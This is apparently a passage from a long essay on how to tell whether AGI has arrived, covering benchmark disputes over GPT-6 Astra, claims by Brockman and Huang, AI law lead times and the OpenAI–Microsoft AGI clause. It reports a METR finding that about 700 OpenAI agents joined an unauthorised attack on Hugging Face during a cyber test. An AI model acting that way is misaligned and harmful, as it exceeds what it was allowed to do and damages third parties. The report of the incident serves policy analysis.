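The FrontierMath result needs some caution because Astra took a corrected second version of the test, so its 97.6% isn't strictly comparable with the 5% from the launch. The test has only about forty problems, and Astra missed one. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publication. One was Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which fell from 87.8% to 78%, though Astra leads with either figure.

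Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described the result as the "end of one era, start of another", but FrontierMath tests only mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which scores ten abilities, so Astra's far greater skill in mathematics would not raise its total score.

### Tyler Cowen and o3

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He invited readers to ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI might be something he knows when he sees it.

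Benchmark results at the time didn't support Cowen. o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an analysis ARC Prize published a few days later. On HLE, the best result on Scale AI's list early that month was 18.8%. Cowen was far too early under every proposed version of the exam rule.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He accused Cowen of lowering the standard for AGI by ignoring existing definitions, including those of the researchers who coined the term. On the classic definition, Marcus wrote, AGI can do roughly anything cognitive that a human can. Others had found within hours that o3 made things up and got only about 87% of sums with two-digit numbers right. Marcus also pointed out that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not.

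That last objection is the most damaging, because if the only standard is one person's impression, nobody else can check whether a system has met it. Much of the rest of Marcus's essay attacks Cowen personally, and errors in arithmetic wouldn't trouble someone who thinks AGI can have odd weaknesses.

Cowen soon wrote a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), saying that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics and that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI. He admitted that some simple questions could still trick it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, took a similar but more hesitant view. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that he didn't know whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI. He proposed the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but still need human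 experts to find where they fail.

By then, Cowen and Mollick largely agreed about what o3 could do, and both knew that it failed some easy tasks. They still disagreed mostly about what "AGI" means. They would have learned more about o3 from a higher or lower exam score, but the score wouldn't have settled how many weaknesses a system can have and still count as AGI.

### "The AGI era"

Some people at OpenAI were already talking about AGI as if it had arrived before GPT-6 Astra came out. In an August interview, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, suggested that society might have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, according to the interview's summary (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

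OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and reports differ on whether the company declared AGI that day. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told journalists Astra qualified as AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

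Brockman's words were less definite than the headlines. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, but did not say which. At the press briefing he went a little further. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

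A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's written announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists its benchmark scores, but does not call it AGI. The company made no formal declaration, and Brockman, its president, was giving a personal opinion when he said that Astra, or a model close to it, was AGI.

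Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra and the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and expected to sell it many more chips. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas and had its own reasons to welcome the news. Earlier that day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

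Huang's claim could be true even though he has an interest in it, but he gave no definition of AGI that anyone could use to check it. He had said in March that AGI had already been achieved, when Lex Fridman suggested a definition based on building a billion-dollar company. If it had, it could not have first arrived in September, unless Huang now meant something else by the term.

Neither man had a reason to single out Astra based on the exam. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2% on HLE with tools such as web search, the lowest of the four models with a score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 63.6%. Two of those rivals were available before September. If the agreed threshold for AGI had been 60% on HLE with tools, Anthropic's models would have passed first and Astra would have failed.

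Brockman cited other evidence, stressing Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does and promoting its ARC-AGI-3 score. Emphasising computer use is sensible under OpenAI's charter definition, which concerns economically valuable work. But as TechRepublic noted, the launch results did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, which is closer to that definition than HLE or ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

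### What the critics said about Astra

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was probably right. In November, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed repeatedly on a few kinds of easy question in Humanity's First Exam, although the human raters made more mistakes overall.

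Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said she doesn't think Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But without a usable definition, nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI, so her reasoning doesn't show that it isn't.

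The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, came closest to this position. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI and that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then assesses Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra has results that bear on some of these tests, but nobody has evaluated it directly on others.

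The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems may together be impressive in many ways without any one of them being general.

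Doubts about the scores continued after the launch. On 8 October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's records relied on heavy prompt optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3, the published evidence suggests Astra's score relied on the harness rather than on prompt optimisation, and the harness's settings weren't specific to the benchmark.

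### Moved goalposts or insufficient tests

Believers in AGI say that whenever a machine passes a test, critics decide the test never mattered. A friend of the Scientific American writer Deni Ellis Béchard argued that if people in 1995 could have seen today's AI systems, most would have called their intelligence humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people keep humanity special by reclassifying an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

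The other explanation is that the tests were never sufficient, so sceptics were right not to accept a pass as proof. People's statements from before a pass help to tell the two explanations apart. Someone who called a test decisive and changed their mind only after a machine passed it moved the goalposts, unlike someone who had said all along that a pass would not be enough.

People changed their minds about whether chess requires general intelligence. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing else of interest. Deep Blue plainly wasn't generally intelligent, so the right conclusion was that chess didn't require general intelligence. Changing a test after a system passes it can therefore be an honest correction, when it turns out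 that a narrow system could pass more easily than anyone had realised.

The Turing test is the best evidence for the claim that people change their standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. Alan Turing proposed the test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, and many people treated it as the standard for decades. Some of those who dismissed GPT-4.5's passing result in 2025 had probably accepted the test before. But philosophers had objected to it long before any machine passed. John Searle argued in 1980 that a system could give convincing answers by following rules, without understanding the answers. Someone who had agreed with Searle could dismiss GPT-4.5's result without changing position.

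The ARC-AGI record supports sceptics who doubt that passing a test proves AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it held to that position when Astra appeared. "Humanity's Last Exam" gives a similar warning in advance about its own test. FrontierMath covers only mathematics, so it is hard to see how passing it could have been enough to establish AGI.

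ARC Prize's earlier benchmarks used tasks that ordinary people could solve, so an AI system that failed them clearly lacked an ordinary human ability. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Most people have never made a notable innovation, so a future system could fail such a test and still match Chollet's description of AGI, which is based on tasks that people find easy. ARC Prize presents this work as research into what AI can't yet do, and it should not treat failure on these harder tests as evidence that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

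Forrester, a research and advisory firm, makes a similar charge against Marcus. He helped develop the ten-ability definition of AGI but judged Huang's claim by ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester considers several of those tasks closer to superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks at the end of 2024, long before Astra, so he didn't invent a new demand to exclude it. But with two published standards, he can choose the stricter one when someone claims to have reached AGI, much as Huang could choose a looser one in March.

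On balance, the test makers' warnings and the narrowness of the tests explain more of the sceptics' response than bad faith does, at least since 2024. Believers can still fairly complain about sceptics who say only which results are not enough, because no one can show that such sceptics have changed a standard they never stated. Chollet and Marcus have at least described results that they would treat as strong evidence.

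### Whether people would accept the next pass

The record gives little reason to expect that a pass on HLE would end the argument. Sceptics could quote the exam's makers instead of inventing a new objection, and believers wouldn't have to wait for a pass. Cowen declared that AGI had arrived when the best HLE scores were far below any suggested pass mark, and Brockman and Huang did so for a model that scored lower than its rivals on the exam.

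A defender can point out that no government, company or group of critics had promised to accept that AGI had arrived at a stated score on Turing's test, Chollet's test or HLE. So these cases can't show that a signed agreement would fail, only that a well-known test doesn't produce agreement just because people talk about it as a milestone.

A signed agreement would also have to be unusually detailed. Suppose the parties had agreed in March 2026 to declare AGI at 85% on ARC-AGI-3, without specifying the harness. In September, OpenAI could have pointed to Astra's 99.9% and its critics to the 62.7%, and each side could have accused the other of breaking the agreement. A similar dispute could have arisen with the Turing test over whether GPT-4.5 was allowed to play a shy young person.

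Even a detailed agreement would bind people to an action more easily than to a belief. A ministry can promise to release money when a model scores 65%, and keep that promise whatever its officials think of the model. But a researcher who promises to call a passing model AGI has good reason to withdraw the promise after learning, as Hofstadter did from Deep Blue, that a machine can pass a test without general ability. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all."

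## The cost of waiting for a pass and the cost of declaring too early

A ministry that keeps its promise to release money when a model scores 65% may still release it too late, because a retraining fund, a new curriculum or a team of inspectors takes time to set up. Whether to wait for a pass therefore depends largely on dates, probabilities and costs.

### When waiting can work

Waiting for a pass is safe only if the pass comes early enough:

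> date of the pass + lead time ≤ date of the effects

AI's effects won't all arrive at once. Attacks by AI agents, fewer entry-level jobs and essays that a chatbot can write may come years apart, so the condition has to hold separately for each effect an institution wants to prepare for.

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the pass mark on HLE is 90% and that scores keep rising as they have so far. A straight line through the raw scores would eventually pass 100%, so the example uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, which grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. The best text-only score rose from 13.4% in January 2025 (−1.87 in log-odds) to 61.4% in September 2026 (0.46), a gain of 2.33 in 20 months, or about 0.117 a month. A score of 90% is 2.20 in log-odds, so reaching it would take a further gain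 of 1.73, or about 15 months at the same rate. The pass would come near the end of 2027. If work on a measure that takes 18 months to prepare began only then, the measure would not take effect until mid-2029.

The line also gives 41% for February 2026, close to the 40.4% that Zhai and colleagues measured. But the scores come from different testers, and the line doesn't account for errors in the answer key, which limit how high scores can go. If we measure progress towards a ceiling of 84.6% instead of 100%, the line reaches 80% after about 14 months instead of 8. It never reaches 90%, so a government that had promised to act at that score might never act.

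On the first line, lowering the pass mark from 90% to 75% brings the pass forward by only about nine months, to between five and six months after September 2026. Nine months is shorter than the lead time of most AI laws that governments have passed so far.

### How long AI laws take to work

The table shows the time between a law's signature or official publication and the day its duties begin.

| Duty | Enacted | Applies from | Lead time |
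|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | July 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 41 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | July 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 49 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Late 2025 | 1 January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Illinois disclosure statements | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 6 months |
| Illinois safety frameworks and independent audits | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 months |

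The EU's high-risk category includes AI systems that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The last duties will therefore apply about seven years after the Commission first suggested them. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026 amid concerns from industry and member states that neither companies nor regulators were ready.

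Much of the delay came from technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to meet a broadly worded duty. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission proposed postponing the compliance deadline in November 2025, but the postponement did not enter into force until 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026).

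American states have moved faster with narrower laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in late 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois modelled its law partly on New York's, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that delaying audits until 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require the state's first public report on serious incidents until January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed it.

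If an AI passed the exam in December 2027 and legislators enacted such laws that day, audits like those in Illinois would begin in mid-2029, and duties like the EU's would begin in May 2031 and January 2032. These dates don't include time for negotiations, which took the EU about three years.

Lead times are partly a choice, and frightened governments can act much faster than this, but acting fast limits what they can do. A government can order a company to switch off a model within a day, but it can't train a hundred auditors in that time. Similarly, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, expects people to remain uncertain about the timing of AI's largest effects until they arrive, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses.

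A defender of the exam rule could propose enacting the law now, with duties that begin automatically when a system passes. This would save the years of negotiation, but it would also mean doing most of the preparation before the pass, which is what the critics want. Companies would still have trouble planning for a trigger with no date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EU lawmakers set fixed dates for the high-risk duties instead of tying them to the publication of standards, so companies know when they have to be ready. They would have no such notice with an exam, because one new model can raise the best score abruptly, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

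Late rules can also fail to cover the systems that made them necessary. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the EU market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design can therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same tool launched a month later. Legislators could write a stricter rule, but it is harder to impose costs on companies that have already sold a product than on companies still designing one.

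### Effects that came before a pass

*Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills that July. The best HLE scores that summer were about 55%, so if preparation for such an incident had waited for a pass mark of 75% or 90%, it would not have started. A pass mark of 50% would have left little time to prepare, because systems had reached it only that year.

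The evidence on jobs is less clear. In an August 2026 update to their research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they weren't claiming that AI had caused general unemployment. How much of the gap AI explains is disputed. Higher interest rates or a reversal of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could also hurt beginners in these occupations more than other workers.

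If AI caused much of the gap, waiting for a pass would especially harm students. Suppose a university waits to redesign a four-year degree until a system passes the exam in December 2027. The new degree could start in September 2028 at the earliest, so its first students would graduate in 2032. Students who began the old degree in 2026 would graduate in 2030, after preparing for entry-level jobs that might have become scarcer.

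Other effects may come long after a pass. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord compared a superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate. Such a system might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism or finance and still lack the experience to edit a newspaper or run a bank. Ord guessed that gaining this experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If he is right, a government could wait for a pass before preparing for AI chief executives and still be in time. But it would be too late if it waited for a pass to prepare for the effects on entry-level jobs, or for attacks that AI agents can already carry out.

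### How likely the event has to be

Nobody knows the dates in the timing condition, so an institution has to decide using probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the event arrives, *C* the cost of preparing and *L* the loss that preparation would avert. An institution that prepares pays *C* whether or not the event arrives. If it doesn't prepare, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so on average it loses *p* × *L*. Preparing is therefore worth it when

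> *p* > *C* / *L*

If preparing costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the institution should prepare once the probability of that loss exceeds 5%. At a probability of 10%, doing nothing costs 2 on average, twice as much as preparing. An institution that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if preparation cost 95% as much as the loss it would avert, which is true of few of the measures under discussion. Waiting for a pass amounts to demanding near certainty, although a pass may not be good evidence that the effects are coming.

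*L* is only the part of the loss that preparation would prevent. If an attack would do 100 units of damage and better defences would prevent a fifth of it, *L* is 20 units.

The calculation compares preparing now with never preparing, but a defender of waiting may want to prepare later. Suppose an institution delays for a year. It earns 0.05 in interest on the money it hasn't spent. There is also a 10% chance that evidence from that year will show the preparation to be unnecessary, which saves another 0.1 on average. The delay therefore saves 0.15. But the institution loses 20 if the effects arrive before it is ready and after it would have been ready without the delay. The delay is a mistake if the chance of this is above 0.15 / 20, or 0.75%.

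Running costs make waiting more attractive. If a safety audit costs 1 every year, starting a year later saves the full 1, so the delay is worth it unless the effects have at least a 5% chance of arriving in that year.

All these numbers are made up, and real ones are hard to find. The rule is also easy to abuse. Someone who claims that a measure would avert a loss 10,000 times its cost can justify it at a probability of 0.01%. The rule works best for measures with small, well-known costs, because even a modest estimate of the loss is enough to justify them.

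### Preparing when AGI may be far away

The sum doesn't depend on expecting AGI soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

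Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Combining two medians is crude, but it gives the right order of magnitude. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 2.1% a year and 10% within five years. That is twice the 5% needed to justify the preparation that costs 1 once. But 2.1% a year is too low to justify starting the audit that costs 1 every year, so on this forecast it would be better to delay the audit.

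The calculation probably understates the case for preparing. Many of AI's effects don't require a system that can beat top professionals in every office job, so they could arrive well before 2050 even if AGI doesn't. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is sceptical that AGI is near. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about 20 years after he made the forecast. If the chance is the same every year, that implies a chance of about 16% within five years. The five-year chance would fall below 5% only if the median were nearly 70 years away, later than 2090.

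A sceptic could object that the chance of AGI arriving isn't the same every year. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, it may be much less likely to arrive in the next five years than in five years in the 2040s. This is a good argument against spending heavily now on measures meant only for AGI, but a weaker one against preparing for cyberattacks or changes in entry-level jobs, which don't depend on the missing idea.

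Ord forecasts the arrival of what he calls transformative AI, a system powerful enough to take over the world and to double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years from now and about a one in five chance that it comes within the next five years. He tells Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and he doubts that self-improving AI will cause a sudden explosion in ability.

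Even so, Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He worries that a minister who hears how uncertain the experts are will pick whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to the mistake of a mayor who learns that a volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but makes no evacuation plan because it probably won't erupt.

Long timelines also make some slow projects worth starting early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to effect on the world, and a new research field can take longer. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Such projects do little good if transformative AI arrives next year, but if it arrives in 2038, people who waited for a clear signal will have missed years in which the projects could have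 grown.

### What can be left until later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave for advanced AI to solve, and they accept that some can wait. For example, if AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than people can, paying for more manual searching today brings little benefit beyond the next few years. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

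They argue against waiting when a problem arrives before the AI that could help with it, when the solution takes years to build, or when the chance to solve it will disappear. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, for example, and may make major agreements about outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, so a bad new one could be very hard to replace.

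Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence creates to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has much less reason to share. A pass on an exam could weaken such a deal before then, because both countries would learn whose system was ahead.

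MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the future AI can help, so their question differs from whether to wait for an exam pass. An AI might pass HLE and still be unable to help, so the case for postponing work until a pass is weaker than the case for postponing it until a capable assistant exists.

If AI improves in small steps, people may never agree that something serious is happening, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. But they want preparations to begin before that point. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance when smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

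The comparison with home insurance works for cheap measures. Insurance costs a small part of what a house is worth, and a family that never has a fire can cancel it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation they recommend costs little if nobody needs it. This is true of training civil servants to use AI, but less obviously true of spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which they also suggest and which would probably be very expensive.

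### What false alarms cost

People who warn of something that doesn't happen lose credibility. Ord expects such a loss in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI improving itself that many news outlets reported as a precise prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord writes that academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people take it as the date when they can start complaining if the event hasn't happened.

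The loss of trust from a false declaration can change whether declaring AGI is worthwhile. Suppose that a public declaration costs 1 in preparation and averts a loss of 20 if it is true. If it is false, the chance that people respond to the next alarm falls from 80% to 40%. If that alarm is real and also involves a loss of 20, the reduced response adds an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. If *p* is the probability that the declaration is true, declaring is worthwhile only if 20*p* > 1 + 8(1 − *p*), so *p* has to exceed 32%, rather than the 5% required when lost trust is ignored.

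An institution can avoid most of this harm by preparing without declaring that AGI has arrived. A hospital can practise working without its computers, and a school can move some essays into the classroom. Bauschard acknowledges that OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" may be marketing, but his case for changing schools would hold even if it were.

Announcements that AGI has arrived also benefit people who sell AI, as Huang's did. They can push a school board or a company into an expensive contract before anyone has checked whether the product meets the buyer's needs. A strict exam gives buyers some protection, because a seller can't announce a pass without a score. But buyers would protect themselves better by testing the product on the work they need it for.

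Early rules can target the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series; the Council and the European Parliament added one later. The final Act required nearly every company that provides or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff understood AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty because it burdened small companies in particular. The regulation also states that delays in setting standards and establishing national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

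In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real". On her view, the postponement only delayed the duties. If they are badly designed, giving companies 16 more months to meet them won't fix the design.

The EU's difficulties are evidence against legislating on a guess, but they don't show that waiting would have worked better. Lawmakers who started in 2027 would still have needed standards and national authorities, and would have had less time to get them. Having a law also made it easier to respond to a new problem. The 2026 regulation added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, a little over four months after the regulation came into force. A ban is simpler than engineering duties, but the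 EU could also build this one on definitions, penalties and authorities it already had.

Illinois may have a similar problem with its definitions. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most qualifying events involve deaths, injuries or very large damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify if nobody was hurt. Legislators probably couldn't have foreseen every kind of incident, which is a reason to make early rules easy to amend. The Act at least requires the state to recommend any changes in its annual report.

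### Measures that should wait for better evidence

False alarms matter most for measures that are expensive or hard to undo. If a measure costs 15 and would avert a loss of 20, the cost rule requires a probability above 75%. A company that dismisses its junior staff because AGI has supposedly arrived may find three years later that it has nobody ready for senior jobs. A school that stops teaching children to write can't give those children the lost years back. So the critics' argument against waiting fails for measures like these, and it makes sense to delay them until the evidence is much stronger.

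Ord gives the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China as a possible example. If transformative AI arrives soon, the restrictions may help the United States stay ahead. If it arrives in 2035, they may have backfired by giving China a reason to build a better chip industry of its own and 13 years to do it. Lifting the restrictions would not take away the expertise China had gained by then.

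Ord nevertheless supports one measure with serious drawbacks, a moratorium on building superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because development would resume only after society had decided the case for it was compelling. He acknowledges that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. We can't decide whether these risks are worth taking from a 5% chance of disaster and an invented loss of 20. His argument also rests on the claim that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe or has the right to build it on everyone's behalf.

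Even for measures with serious downsides, a pass on HLE is rarely the right evidence to wait for. A company thinking of replacing its accountants needs to know how often a system gets the accounts wrong. The developers' danger thresholds are closer to what a government would need before restricting a model.

Cheap preparation makes it safer to wait for such evidence because it shortens the lead time. The Illinois law gives the first companies it covers 18 months before audits become compulsory. A developer that grows large enough to be covered later will have only 90 days, since the auditors and rules should already exist. If a government had trained auditors and drafted rules before a pass in December 2027, audits could begin in March 2028 instead of mid-2029.

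## Other rules for declaring AGI

Auditors can train and schools can change their exams without anyone announcing that AGI has arrived. Some people will still want an announcement, because a contract or law depends on it or because they want to stop executives from making their own. Instead of relying on an exam, a panel of experts could give a verdict, judges could test a system on real work, or researchers could replace the single threshold with a scale. These rules can use more evidence than an exam, but outsiders would find the results harder to check.

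### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been reached.

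OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. According to December 2024 press reports that Willison quotes, they agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability" to generate all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but a company could reach that figure with a narrow product that sold well. The word "ability" also left room to argue about whether a system could generate profits that OpenAI had not yet earned.

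Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with those that replaced them on 27 April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
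| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue once AGI was verified, so the two companies had opposite interests in the verdict and would have had good reason to care who sat on the panel. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year owes another company a tenth of it until a panel finds that AGI exists. For each year earlier that the panel makes this finding, the first company saves $5 billion.

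The announcement did not name the members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how they would settle a disagreement. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The public announcements did not include that definition.

A panel can consider things that an exam leaves out, such as whether a system remembers what it learns or needs constant checking. Developers also can't train a model on questions the panel hasn't written yet. But this panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. TechRadar rightly stressed that the company could no longer declare AGI by itself. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but would not have prevented a late one. If a declaration had also brought costly safety duties, OpenAI could have avoided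 them by not making one, because the panel would then never have met.

The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that under the April amendment its payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was dead, and The Decoder reported outright that it was gone. Brockman said in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect, which supports both accounts.

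The companies did not explain the change, so it is not evidence that they found the panel unworkable. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that they had now redesigned the same threshold twice in seven years. Two companies can do that whenever both agree, but a country that writes another organisation's definition of AGI into its own law has no say when that organisation revises it.

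### Ten tasks and a multi-day job

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks that have little in common. They describe four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
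| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write books of Pulitzer standard; write screenplays of Oscar standard; make scientific discoveries of Nobel standard; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

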